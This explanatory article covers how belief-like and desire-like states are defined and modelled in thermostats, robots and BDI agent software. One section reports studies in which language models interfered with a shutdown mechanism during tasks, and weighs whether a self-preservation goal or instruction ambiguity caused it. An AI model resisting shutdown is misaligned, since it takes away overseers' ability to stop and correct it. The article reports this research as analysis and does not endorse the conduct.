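# Belief-like and desire-like states in AI agents: how the two are modelled and where the distinction fails

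## What belief-like and desire-like states are

A belief-like state is an internal state of an agent that records how things are. A desire-like state pushes the agent to make things a certain way, or to keep them that way. People constantly use this pair to explain each other's behaviour, as when we say that someone took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers and engineers also apply it to animals and machines. They add "-like" to avoid claiming that a robot, for example, believes or wants anything in the full human sense.

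The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman (1993), in *The mind as a control system*, uses a thermostat as his simplest example of a system with both belief-like and desire-like states. The room's temperature sets the belief-like state, B1, through a sensor, and a person sets the desire-like state, D1, by turning a knob. The heater turns on when B1 is below D1 and off when B1 is above D1. Neither state can control the heater alone, since a reading of 17 degrees calls for heat only if the setting is higher, and a setting of 20 degrees can't be acted on without a reading to compare it with.

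Sloman thought it silly to argue about whether a thermostat really desires a room at 20 degrees. Both sides agree that the device has two states at once, with different functions. They disagree about how much of human wanting a thing must have before we can say it desires something, and no discovery about thermostats will settle that. Sloman used "belief-like" and "desire-like" as provisional labels for the difference in function, until somebody had a better theory and better words. His larger aim was to persuade readers that studying a mind as a control system is more fruitful than studying it as a computational one. Studying it as a control system means asking what states exist in it at the same time and how each affects the others.

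John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, ascribed three beliefs to a thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979): the room is too cold, the room is too hot, and the room is OK. He also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be OK. McCarthy admitted that he did this partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy, and that anyone can understand a thermostat without it. He still held that the ascription was legitimate, and even slightly useful, because the same three beliefs can be ascribed to thermostats that measure and represent temperature by different mechanisms.

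McCarthy also offered a second version, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He was not sure which version was better. The second is much closer to Sloman's. "Too cold" already has the setting folded into it: the same 17 degrees is too cold for one knob position and fine for another, so a device with only the three original beliefs has no state that simply records the temperature. McCarthy noticed where this would start to matter. Anyone who wants to allow for a faulty thermometer, he wrote, will need to ascribe beliefs about what the temperature is. (That he called the setting a belief too, where Sloman called it desire-like, is a difference with a long philosophical argument behind it.)

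### From causes to functions

In 1993, Sloman defined belief-like and desire-like states by the direction of causation. Causes flow into a belief-like state, so B1 rises when the room warms up. A desire-like state is one that causes flow out of, so when D1 rises, the room warms up after a while.

This definition is a good first approximation, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two states even in the thermostat. D1 also has a cause, the hand on the knob, and B1 also has effects, since a drop in the reading turns on the heater. Any state in a working control system has both causes and effects, so the definition depends on which of them are important. Hunger shows the problem more clearly. It is about as desire-like as a state can be, yet the condition of the body causes it every few hours.

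McCarthy imagined a thermostat with its wires to the furnace cut, and asked whether it still knows that the room is too cold. He wanted to answer yes, because that description would help someone repairing it. Likewise, the thermostat's setting can no longer affect the room, but nobody would conclude that the thermostat has stopped having a setting.

Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz (2005), in *The architectural basis of affective states and processes*, defined both states by function instead. Their subject was emotion and motivation in robots, and they wanted concepts that an engineer could use to specify a design as well as a scientist to state a theory. The definitions come in three steps:

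- A control state is an internal state that affects what a system does, or would do, under various conditions.
- A desire-like state is a control state whose function is to get the system to change or preserve something, which may be a part of the system itself.
- A belief-like state is a control state whose function is to supply information that desire-like states can use in carrying out theirs.

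A state's function is what it is there to do, and it can have that function even when it fails to perform it. A sensor that reads four degrees low is still there to supply the temperature, so B1 remains belief-like when it is wrong, and D1 remains desire-like when the wires are cut. The words "would do" and "preserve" are needed because a desire-like state can exist without prompting any action. When the room is already at 20 degrees, the heater is off, but D1 is still present, and the heater would turn on if an open window cooled the room.

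A belief-like state is defined by its role in serving desire-like states, but the definition of a desire-like state doesn't mention beliefs. On this account, a system could have desires without beliefs (for example, a crude system that pushes in one direction whatever the circumstances), but a store of information that could never serve any goal would not count as a set of beliefs. Anyone who thinks that beliefs aim at truth whether or not they are useful will disagree. The definitions also assume that we can find out what a state's function is. We can ask the designer of a thermostat, but the function is much harder to determine for an animal or a program shaped by training.

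### Need sensors, fact sensors and an apple

Sloman and colleagues explain the two sorts of state partly by the two sorts of sensor a system can have. They use "need" to mean whatever a system requires to keep going or to do what it is for, whether or not anything feels that need. A need sensor detects that the system lacks something and sets off activity to supply it. A fact sensor detects that something is the case, without being tied to any particular need.

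When an animal's blood sugar is low, a need sensor triggers hunger, and the animal starts looking for food. Its eyes act as a fact sensor when they register an apple on a branch. The apple is there whether the animal is starving or has just eaten. A hungry animal will use this information to get a meal, one with young may use it to feed them, and one that is full may remember the tree or do nothing.

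Hunger is what the chapter calls a direct control state. It is tied to a specific need from the moment it arises, and it pushes the animal towards meeting that need. Registering the apple is a mediated control state. It can greatly change what the animal does, but only through a desire-like state, and working out which need it bears on, if any, may take a lot of processing. Mediated states can still have strong and immediate effects. For example, an animal with a standing tendency to avoid leopards will act at once when it glimpses one.

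A simpler creature might have its apple detector connected straight to its jaw, so that it bites whenever an apple comes into view, whether or not it has been fed. The detector's state has one fixed job, which covers both believing that there is an apple and desiring to bite, so there seems to be little point in asking which of the two it is. A design may or may not separate belief-like states from desire-like ones. A system with ten kinds of fact and ten kinds of goal needs up to a hundred dedicated connections if each pairing has its own, but only twenty states if facts and goals are separate and a common mechanism combines them.

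### What a thermostat lacks

Only one component uses B1, the temperature reading. If other parts of a house can also access it, a frost alarm, a window opener and a fuel-saving routine can all use it. The same reading then serves several goals, and a correction to it reaches all of them at once. The goals may also conflict, which cannot happen in a device with only one goal.

D1 changes only when a person turns the knob. In a more complex system, one desire-like state can change another. For example, the goal of saving fuel might lower the setting at midnight and raise it again at six. The setting now has a cause inside the system, but it is still desire-like because its function is still to bring the room to a given temperature. The definition by function again handles this case better than the definition by causes.

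A thermostat also cannot detect its own mistakes, because it acts on B1 whether or not B1 is accurate. If it had a second thermometer, or predicted that ten minutes of heating would raise the reading by a degree, a mismatch could show up inside the system. McCarthy wanted the heating in his own house to be able to detect its mistakes. It did not represent its failure to shut off the hot water, so it could neither report the failure nor work round it. He sketched a better system that would represent whether its actions had succeeded.

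Sloman's list also includes plan-like and imagination-like states, and he never meant belief-like and desire-like to be the only two kinds. A plan-like state holds a course of action ready, such as heating the bedrooms first and then the hall, unless the tank is low. An imagination-like state describes a situation that is neither actual nor wanted, such as how cold the hall would get if someone left the door open all night. It has content, as a belief does, but the fact that the door is shut is no reason to revise it, and the system should not try to bring the situation about. Planning depends on states like this because a planner has to consider actions that it will end up rejecting.

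### Terms from decision theory and machine learning

People who build such systems seldom use the words "belief" and "desire". They have their own terms, which a more complex heating controller can illustrate.

The controller is an agent, meaning a system that takes in observations and selects actions. A language model is also an agent when it runs in a loop where it can issue commands and see the results. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from its current state or observations. The thermostat's policy fits in one line, while a large neural network's may be spread over billions of numbers.

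In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, the agent receives a number called the reward after each step. Its designers train or build it to accumulate as much reward as it can. For the controller, the reward might be a point for every minute in which the occupied rooms are comfortable, minus the cost of the fuel. A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a state or an action. Starting the boiler at five in the afternoon uses fuel and earns nothing at first, but it can still have a high value if people come home at six. A world model is the part of an agent that predicts the effects of its actions, such as how long the house takes to warm up when it is freezing outside.

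Decision theory describes the same choice in terms of probability and utility. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is, here by the agent's own lights. A utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the agent. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all its possible outcomes *o*, of the probability of each times its worth:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

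Suppose that a warm house on the owner's return has a utility of 10, heating it early has a utility of −3, and everything else has a utility of 0. If the controller assigns a probability of 0.7 to the owner returning at six o'clock, heating early has an expected utility of 0.7 × (10 − 3) + 0.3 × (−3) = 4. Leaving the boiler off has an expected utility of 0, so the controller turns it on. If the probability were below 0.3, the controller would leave it off. The probabilities correspond roughly to belief-like states and the utilities roughly to desire-like ones. The formula keeps them in separate factors, so an engineer can change one without changing the other.

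Direction of fit, a term from philosophy, describes whether a state or the world should change when the two do not match. If the room is at 18 degrees and B1 stands at 15, B1 is wrong and should change to match the room. If D1 stands at 20 in the same room, D1 is not wrong, and the room should change instead. Philosophers dispute what "should" means here, but as a rule of thumb, direction of fit sorts most cases correctly.

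### Which of the two is at fault

A thermostat's owner wants the room at 20 degrees, but it keeps settling at 24. Someone may have turned the knob to 24, or the knob may be at 20 while the sensor sits in a draught and reads four degrees low. You can't tell which from the room's temperature alone.

The two faults need different repairs, though. Recalibrating the sensor against an accurate thermometer fixes the second fault but not the first. A thermostat set to 24 already reads the temperature correctly, and more accurate readings will only help it hold the room at 24 more exactly. In general, evidence corrects a false belief but leaves an unwanted goal unchanged, or makes the system better at pursuing it. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and change the goal to compensate for a false belief. The owner with the draughty sensor can turn the knob down to 16, and the room will settle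 at a pleasant 20, but once somebody fixes the draught it will settle at 16.

One of McCarthy's main reasons for ascribing beliefs to programs was that it helps people diagnose faults. A person can often identify a fault as a false belief by reasoning in general terms about what information the program has, then examine only enough of the code to find how the program represents that belief and what caused it. His example was a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. When a user complains that the system will not run his job, it may believe that he does not want to run, has only just run, or has used up his quota. A person can test each possibility while knowing surprisingly little about the program's inner workings. Belief-desire-intention software makes it even easier to ask what a program believes, because it stores beliefs and goals separately.

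His own heating system shows how the method can mislead. When it was too hot upstairs, he considered two possible false beliefs: either the upstairs thermostat believed the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat believed the water was cold. In fact, the controller had tried to shut off the hot water and a valve had stuck, so no belief or goal in the system was wrong. Someone who insisted on finding a faulty belief or goal would have kept replacing good thermostats.

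The same diagnosis matters more with language models. In a test environment built by Palisade Research, models working on a task sometimes interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down. One explanation is a goal of self-preservation, which would be alarming. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a brief investigation of this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company's interpretability team read the model's reasoning and found that it was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The model stopped resisting when the team stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown came first.

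That is decent evidence against a fixed goal of staying switched on, because a clarification probably wouldn't remove such a goal. It is weaker evidence that the fault was merely a false belief. An instruction may tell a language model which of its tasks has priority, or it may give the model a new goal, and the resistance would stop either way. The diagnosis also may not apply to other systems. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, which differed widely in how readily they resisted. Resistance also depended on how strong and clear the instruction was.

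## Criteria for telling a belief-like state from a desire-like one

To trace an agent's fault to a false belief or an unwanted goal, we have to know which of its internal states are belief-like and which are desire-like. Philosophers have looked for a criterion that would sort any agent's states into these two kinds, even when there is no designer to ask. The proposed criteria are easiest to compare on a machine with very few parts.

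A warehouse robot moves a single crate among eight numbered bays. It has two memory registers, X and Y, each of which holds a bay number. A ceiling camera writes to X and a human dispatcher writes to Y. When the numbers differ, the robot picks up the crate from the bay in X and takes it to the bay in Y. It is clear from the wiring diagram that X is the belief-like state and Y the desire-like one. But when the crate is in bay 4 and belongs there, someone who opened the robot without the diagram would find the same number in both registers. They could read either register as "the crate is in bay 4", so the difference between the two can't lie in their content.

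### Direction of fit

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known illustration of direction of fit in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man has "butter" on his list and comes home with margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he can't fix it by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter" for the same purchase, the mistake is in his record, and he should change the word.

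Suppose a forklift driver in the warehouse moves the crate from bay 4 to bay 2 while the camera is off. The 4 in X is now a mistake, but the 4 in Y is not. If the robot then moves the crate to bay 5, the mistake is in the robot's action. Anscombe likewise placed the shopper's mistake in his performance. The later slogan that the world "should" fit our desires goes further and is harder to defend, because the crate's being in bay 2 is not itself a mistake.

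In 1994, Michael Smith tried to replace the talk of mistakes with a description of what the two states tend to do. Very roughly, he wrote, a belief that p tends to go out of existence when the agent has a perception with the content that not-p. A desire that p tends to endure through the same perception and disposes the agent to bring p about. Smith is a prominent defender of the Humean view of motivation. Law explains in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that, on this view, an agent may believe anything but will act only if a separate desire contributes.

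The robot behaves as Smith's test requires. When someone moves the crate to bay 2 in view of the camera, X changes from 4 to 2, Y stays at 4, and the wheels start turning.

Lloyd Humberstone had offered a different account in 1992, which defines the two states by the agent's intentions about them. Believing p involves an intention not to believe p if p is false, and wanting p involves an intention that p should come about, given that one wants it. In his notation, where B stands for believing and W for wanting:

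Belief: Intend(¬B*p* / ¬*p*)

Desire: Intend(*p* / W*p*)

The robot has no intentions about its own registers, so on Humberstone's account neither X nor Y qualifies as belief-like or desire-like. Human desires are also a problem for the account, because a smoker who is trying to quit may badly want a cigarette without intending to have one. And an intention is itself a desire-like state, so the formula for belief relies on half of the distinction it was meant to explain.

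### Stubborn beliefs and fickle desires

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, call Smith's test an admirable expression of the idea but argue that it fails. They give counterexamples for both belief and desire. Fred remains sure that it will not rain even as black clouds approach and he admits that it looks like rain. Jim believes that 2 + 2 = 4 and would keep believing it whatever the appearances. By Smith's test, neither man believes what he says he believes. Sue wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win, but she stops wanting this once they start losing, so by the same test she never wanted it.

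All three have counterparts in the warehouse. Around noon, sunlight on the polished floor makes the camera falsely detect a crate in bay 7, so the engineers program the robot to discard readings from that strip. X then stays at 4 even when the robot perceives the crate in bay 7. The robot also keeps the number of bays in read-only memory, which no camera image can change. For a counterpart to Sue, suppose a programmer adds a rule that copies X into Y after three failed attempts to move a jammed crate. Y now changes in response to the facts, but while it held 4, it set the destination just as it did before the rule was added.

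A defender of Smith can point to the word "tends" and argue that a belief may have some tendency to give way to a contrary perception even when something else holds it in place. The defender can add that without that tendency, it is hard to say what would give the perception its content. Sobel and Copp reply that an experienced driver who seems to see puddles on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. For awkward desires, Smith suggested looking at betting, since someone who wants p will buy tickets in a lottery with p as the prize. This test fails for Sue's desire, because she wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, and a lottery can't award that. Perhaps Sue only wants to be rooting for the winner, whoever it is. Even then, she can get what she wants only by forming a desire for a particular team to win.

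Sobel and Copp think these cases come from a deeper problem with the perception that is supposed to distinguish beliefs from desires. Perceiving *that* the road is wet implies believing it, so a test that relied on perceiving-that would explain belief in terms of belief. Smith avoids this circularity with his phrase "a perception with the content that not-p", which also covers illusions. But an agent who takes a perception for an illusion will ignore it. If we count only perceptions that the agent treats as evidence, the circularity returns, because treating something as evidence means believing that it supports a conclusion.

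They also try allowing any state with the content that not-p, and looking at which states it drives out. This fails because there are states besides beliefs and desires. A new desire not to visit Paris tends to drive out an intention to visit Paris, but the intention is not a belief. Settled contentment with never having seen Paris can drive out the desire to see it.

I think an engineer can avoid the circularity more easily than a philosopher can. She doesn't need the word "perception", because she can identify the camera's signal by the cable it arrives on and then watch what it does to each register. As the discarded strip of floor shows, she still has to know which signals the robot uses and which it filters out. Her test is also specific to this robot, since another will have different cables and filters. It falls short of a definition of belief, but it is often all she needs.

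### What a state ought to do

Some philosophers respond by defining direction of fit in terms of "should" again. Gregory (2012) raises problems for both Smith and Humberstone in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, and argues for a normative account instead. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition of desire, on which a desire that P gives you "a subjective reason to make P the case" if P is not the case. Sue's fickleness is not a problem for this account, because her desire gave her a reason to cheer for as long as it lasted.

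Sobel and Copp had already raised two objections to normative accounts in general. First, if a belief ought to be held only when it is true, while a desire may properly be held when it is unsatisfied, we need to know how being true differs from being satisfied, which direction of fit was supposed to explain. The second objection, which seems to me stronger, is that we ought to revise a state in the light of evidence because it is a belief, so the "ought" can't be what makes it one. They compare murder, which is wrong because of non-moral facts about the killing.

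The robot fits their diagnosis well. X ought to match the crate's position because the wheel controller will drive to whatever bay X contains. Without that dependence, there would be no reason for X to match anything. Sobel and Copp leave open an account of this kind, on which beliefs and desires differ in many roles, including the inferences they take part in, and direction of fit is only an intuitive summary of those differences.

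Direction of fit may also come in degrees. A forum post called *Direction of fit* gives a second-hand description of a robot that shakes hands. The robot starts with an expectation of how the handshake will go, and a single parameter sets how much it revises that expectation as it feels the other person's grip. At a low setting it hardly revises the expectation and forces the other person's hand to follow, and at a high setting it goes limp. The expectation acts like a desire at low settings and like a belief at high ones, with no obvious point where it changes from one to the other. The post applies the same idea to a chatbot that refuses to discuss some subject. We could say that the model wants its assistant character to avoid the subject, or that it firmly expects the character never to discuss it, and on this view the two explanations are nearly equivalent.

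### Function by history and function by present role

Ruth Millikan starts from what a state is for, which she determines from its history. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) defines the "proper function" of a type of thing as, roughly, what it has been doing that accounts for its continued reproduction. A thing need not perform its function often. The eyeblink reflex is for keeping things out of the eye, even though it may fire uselessly many times for each time it does so. Likewise, most of our desires may go unsatisfied, and some, such as the desire to square the circle, never could be satisfied.

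She defines the two kinds of representation asymmetrically. A representation is directive when it has the proper function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about what it represents. A representation is descriptive when the mechanisms that use it can do their own jobs in the designed way only if a certain condition holds. For example, my belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet will help me stay dry only if there is one there, and that is the condition under which the belief is true.

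*Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains the account in terms of a producer, which makes the sign, and a consumer, which uses it. In the warehouse, the camera produces X, the dispatcher produces Y, and the wheel controller consumes both. The controller can collect the crate only if the crate is at the position X represents, so X is descriptive. The controller's job is to make the crate's position match Y, so Y is directive. This handles the sunlit floor, because the controller still relies on X for the crate's position at noon, even if X doesn't respond to the camera then.

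Sloman and his co-authors also define the two states by function, but for them a control state's function is what it does or would do under various conditions. You can find that out by examining the machine, without knowing where it came from.

For most robots the two ways of fixing function agree, because a manufacturer goes on copying a part that does its job. To pull them apart we need a robot with no such past. Suppose that a technician plugs together boards from a bin of scrap, with no design in mind, and by an enormous coincidence the result matches the warehouse robot down to the last bit of memory. It fetches the crate perfectly on its first morning. By Sloman's standard it has a belief-like state and a desire-like state as soon as it is switched on. By Millikan's it has neither, since nothing in it exists because of what earlier copies did. (An ordinary prototype is a less clear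 case, since its designer's intentions may give its parts functions before anyone has copied them.)

Sloman's answer seems right for a person who has to work alongside the new robot, but the appeal to history has an advantage when a robot is faulty. Suppose a factory worker crosses two wires in one robot, so that its wheel controller takes the crate's location from Y and its destination from X. In the first moments after assembly, X works as a destination. If only present behaviour mattered, we would have to say that this robot has an unusual goal and needs no repair. If history also counts, we can say that X is still a record of the crate's position and that the robot is wired wrongly. A defender of Sloman's view can reply that X's present role depends on more than the two crossed wires. The camera still writes to X, the dispatcher still writes to Y, and the machine as a whole makes sense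 only with the wires the other way round. I think this reply works for this robot, but it is weaker for machines whose layout nobody planned.

Ward (2026) proposes a stricter condition on directive states, also based on what they do at present. William Ramsey had challenged anyone who calls an internal state a representation to say what job it does as a representation. Ward answers that directive states help to explain how a system reaches the same outcome under varying conditions. A directive state must therefore make a specific causal contribution to the outcome that is separable from any particular behaviour. Y passes, because the robot will get the crate to bay 4 from any starting point, by whatever route is clear. A register that held the command "forward two metres" would also control the wheels, but it would fail because it is tied to one particular movement. Ward concludes that we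 should call far fewer states directive.

### Beliefs and desires as a way of predicting

Daniel Dennett's criterion is based on predicting what a system will do, so it can be applied without opening the robot. He distinguished three ways of making such predictions. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance relies on the assumption that the system will work as designed. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent: you work out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its situation, and you predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. For Dennett, a system that you can reliably and extensively predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

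A visitor to the warehouse who has never heard of X or Y could tell the robot's belief-like states from its desire-like ones within minutes. She sees the robot repeatedly return the crate to bay 4 and concludes that it wants the crate there. When it drives to an empty bay after a camera failure, she says that it thinks the crate is still there.

A robot could bring a crate to bay 4 from anywhere in the building using only wiring that turns each camera picture directly into a wheel movement. An observer could predict its behaviour as well as that of a robot with a separate desire-like state, so Dennett would ascribe the same desire to both. A follower of Sloman who opened the machine would find no such state, and a dispatcher who wanted the crate in bay 6 would have to rewire the whole robot.

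Dennett himself described one such case, in which the designer of a chess program criticized a rival program by saying that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". No line of the rival program contained anything of the sort, but the remark was still true and useful. To answer the charge that this makes beliefs mere fictions, Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. He argued that they would still miss something real, because a stockbroker's order to buy 500 shares is part of a pattern that shows up only when we describe people as believing and wanting things.

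I think Dennett is right that the pattern of behaviour is real. But the intentional stance gives little help to someone who has to change a robot's goal without changing its information, because two machines that behave the same way may need entirely different repairs.

### States that pass both tests

Some states are both belief-like and desire-like, and Millikan holds that these are older than states that are only one or the other. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. One example is the call a hen gives her chicks when she finds food. The call is directive because its function is to get the chicks to the food. It is also descriptive because it can do that only if there is food where the hen is calling. Its directive content is roughly "come here and eat", and its descriptive content is roughly "there is food here".

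Millikan argues that such a call is more primitive than a belief or a desire, not a combination of the two. An animal can use a purely descriptive state only by combining it with a goal, and a pure goal only by combining it with facts, so an animal with such states must also be able to draw practical inferences. The chick doesn't need this ability, because the call makes it run to the food directly, without first combining a belief that there is food by the fence with a desire to eat and concluding that it should go there. If the food is somewhere else, the chick runs there instead.

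Even an inner map need not be a set of beliefs. There is evidence that a honeybee that follows another bee's dance marks the nectar's location on a mental map. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect nectar, Millikan says, the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation. It would start to look like a belief if the bee could also use it for something else, or store it for no particular purpose.

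Millikan suspects that human intentions belong in this group too. Someone who intends to spend Friday in Leeds acts on that intention when she catches the train, and she also relies on it as a fact about her future when she turns down a dinner in London. Millikan argues that the brain would waste space by storing a second copy for the second use. An intention's descriptive and directive contents are the same, unlike those of the hen's call. She finds the same two functions in sentences such as "we don't eat peas with our fingers", which an adult can use both to describe how people behave and to instruct a child to behave that way.

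A small change to the warehouse robot would make register Y both belief-like and desire-like. Suppose a scheduling program reads Y to predict where the crate will be at noon, and assigns bay 2 to another delivery on that basis. Y still directs the wheels, but it now also serves as the scheduler's forecast. If the crate jams on the way, the 4 stored in Y is a false forecast but still a good destination. Anscombe's question about where the mistake lies therefore has a different answer for each use of the register.

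X is also less purely belief-like than it looked. Sloman and his co-authors concede that a sensor which keeps itself accurate also serves a desire-like function. If the ceiling camera wipes its lens when the picture blurs, and looks again when two pictures disagree, it is working to preserve the match between X and the crate. In this robot we can assign the two functions to different parts, because X supplies the information and the lens-wiping routine protects it. In a more compact device one circuit may do both, and then we have to apply the labels to its functions rather than to the circuit.

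Millikan's theory may make these double states too common. It is a form of teleosemantics, which explains what a representation means by its biological function. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, then the core claims of teleosemantics imply that *all* representations are. The problem arises because Millikan defines even an ordinary belief by what its users need in order to do their jobs. If Artiga is right, the theory can't distinguish the hen's call from my belief about the umbrella. The observation about chicks and inference would still hold, because it concerns the number of steps between signal and action, which we can count without any theory of meaning.

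### One bit about the world and one bit about the act

A simple signalling game shows how belief-like and desire-like states can coincide. The philosopher David Lewis devised such games to explain how words could acquire meanings without prior agreement, and Brian Skyrms later studied how the signals evolve and measured the information in them.

In a simplified warehouse with two bays, left and right, the crate is equally likely to be in either. The camera detects the crate and turns on a red or green light. The wheel controller receives only the light signal and drives left or right. Both parts succeed if the robot reaches the crate, and neither light has a meaning at the start. The camera has four possible rules (a different light for each bay, in either order, always red, or always green), and the controller also has four, which makes sixteen combinations. In two of them the robot always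 finds the crate, in two it always goes the wrong way, and in the other twelve it succeeds half the time. Skyrms showed that simple trial and error can lead the two parts to one of the two perfect combinations, such as red for left and green for right.

Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Before the light comes on, the probability that the crate is on the left is 1/2. After a red light it is 1, so the light carries log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit about the crate. The probability that the robot will drive left also goes from 1/2 to 1, so the red light carries one bit about the act too. In this game, you can translate the red light equally well as "the crate is on the left" or "go left".

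Lewis suggested that whether a signal is more like a statement or a command depends on who deliberates. It is more like a statement if the receiver is free to decide what to do in light of it, and more like a command if the sender decides and the receiver merely complies. Simon Huttegger built this suggestion into evolutionary models of the signalling game, where it matters which player has to work out the right act. Kevin Zollman also added structure to the basic game to separate assertions from directives.

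A small change to the warehouse game shows how extra structure can help. The robot's task is now equally likely to be fetching the crate or keeping clear of it by driving to the other bay.

- **Only the wheel controller knows the task.** The camera still sends red for a crate on the left. That is one bit about the crate. By itself it now carries no information about the act, because the robot is as likely to drive right as left. The red light has become a report.
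- **Only the camera knows the task.** It works out the right act and sends red whenever the robot should go left, either to fetch a crate on the left or to avoid one on the right. The light carries one bit about the act and none about where the crate is, so it has become an order. (It does still carry one bit about the combination of crate and task.)

The robot drives to the right place in both versions, but they differ in when the fact is combined with the goal. If this happens after the signal, the signal is belief-like, and if it happens before, the signal is the product of a decision and works as an instruction.

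### Which criterion an engineer can check

Direction of fit is most useful at the design stage. For every variable in a specification, you can ask which should change when the variable and the warehouse don't match. If the answer is both, as it was for Y once the scheduler began to read it, the variable should probably be split in two. A part's history helps you decide whether it is broken or merely unusual, if records of that history exist. Dennett's intentional stance is the one to use when you can't inspect the agent's internals or need a prediction quickly.

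Present role is the criterion an engineer can check directly on a machine. If she writes a false 6 into X, the robot heads for bay 6 to collect a crate that isn't there, until the next camera image overwrites the number. If she writes a 6 into Y, the robot takes the crate to bay 6 and leaves it there, whatever the camera shows. She can then change Y several times to see whether the robot can use the same X for each new destination. She can't repeat this test with the hen's call, because she could change no part of the call to send the chicks to water while still indicating where the food is.

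## Building beliefs and goals as separate stores

An engineer can test the warehouse robot's registers one at a time because each holds a single number in a known place. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) design applies the same kind of separation to a whole program. A BDI agent keeps its beliefs in one store, its goals in another, and its intentions, the courses of action it has already settled on, in a third. The warehouse robot had no store for intentions.

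### Why intentions got a store of their own

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson explained intentional action with only a desire and a belief. On his account, someone who intentionally flips a switch wants the room lit and believes that flipping the switch will light it, and her intention consists only of that desire and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) recounts that Davidson later saw that this leaves out intentions for the future. A person may intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, when there is no action yet for the desire and belief to explain.

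In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued that intentions are distinct from beliefs and desires. People settle on plans in advance, sometimes when their desires and beliefs make the options equally attractive. A driver who likes the coast road and the motorway equally can decide tonight to take the coast road tomorrow, and arrange to meet a friend along it. Her desires and beliefs favoured neither road, so they can't explain why she now plans around one of them.

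Intentions also have to fit together in a way that desires don't. Bratman could reasonably want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing that he couldn't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. He calls a set of intentions strongly consistent if a single plan containing them all could succeed in a world where the agent's beliefs are true. He requires this because people form intentions in advance largely to coordinate what they do, and a plan that can't succeed doesn't help them do that.

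The requirement doesn't cover everything an agent tries to do. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. He knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets. But each target is hard to hit, and trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. If he hits the first target, he does so intentionally. If he must therefore have intended to hit it, then by symmetry he also intended to hit the second, and his sensible strategy would make him irrational. Bratman concludes that we can do something intentionally without intending to do it. A program that blocked every pair of incompatible aims would therefore also block some good strategies.

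Other philosophers still deny that intention is a third kind of state, separate from belief and desire. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that an intention is a desire paired with a belief. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, hold that to intend to do something is just to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, thinks an agent's designer can leave this dispute open. Mere desires and intentions do different jobs in the program, which is reason enough to store them separately, even if intentions turn out to be made of beliefs and desires.

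### Deciding with limited time

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a software design. Recalculating the expected utility of every available action at every moment takes time, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change in a way that makes the answer wrong.

Settled plans reduce how much an agent has to calculate. Once she has planned to attend a meeting, she only has to work out how to get there. She can ignore options that would make her miss it, and when she makes other plans, she can assume she will be at the meeting. Her plans can also leave details open. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy it that leaves open how she will pay, since she could use a card.

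In this design, one component proposes ways of carrying out existing plans, and another proposes options when the environment changes. A compatibility filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, and a deliberation process weighs the rest. The designer also specifies when the agent will consider an incompatible option anyway. Cariani gives the example of someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical. A favourite artist then announces a concert near her home. The filter would normally discard the concert, but an override lets her compare the two, and she may still choose New York.

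The override has to take much less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. It will therefore make mistakes, sometimes reopening a plan that deliberation then confirms and sometimes ignoring an option that deliberation would have chosen. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect the agent can check with almost no computation. A delivery robot, for example, could check for an "urgent" flag on a new order.

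### From a decision tree to a control loop

Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky built a working program of this kind in the 1980s, the Procedural Reasoning System, which engineers applied to fault diagnosis on the space shuttle. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, set out the theory behind it and its successor, using air traffic control as their main example. An air traffic system has to store beliefs from one reading to the next because no single reading shows the wind everywhere. It also has to store its intentions, which record its last decision, so that it doesn't have to make that decision again. It needs objectives too, but Rao and Georgeff think a program could generate these afresh at each moment without storing them.

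They connected the three to decision theory by breaking down a decision tree, a diagram of an agent's choices and the chance events that affect them. Suppose a robot can take the lift or the ramp. The lift has a 0.8 probability of working, and taking it is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The ramp is worth 6 either way. The expected utility of the lift is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot should take it.

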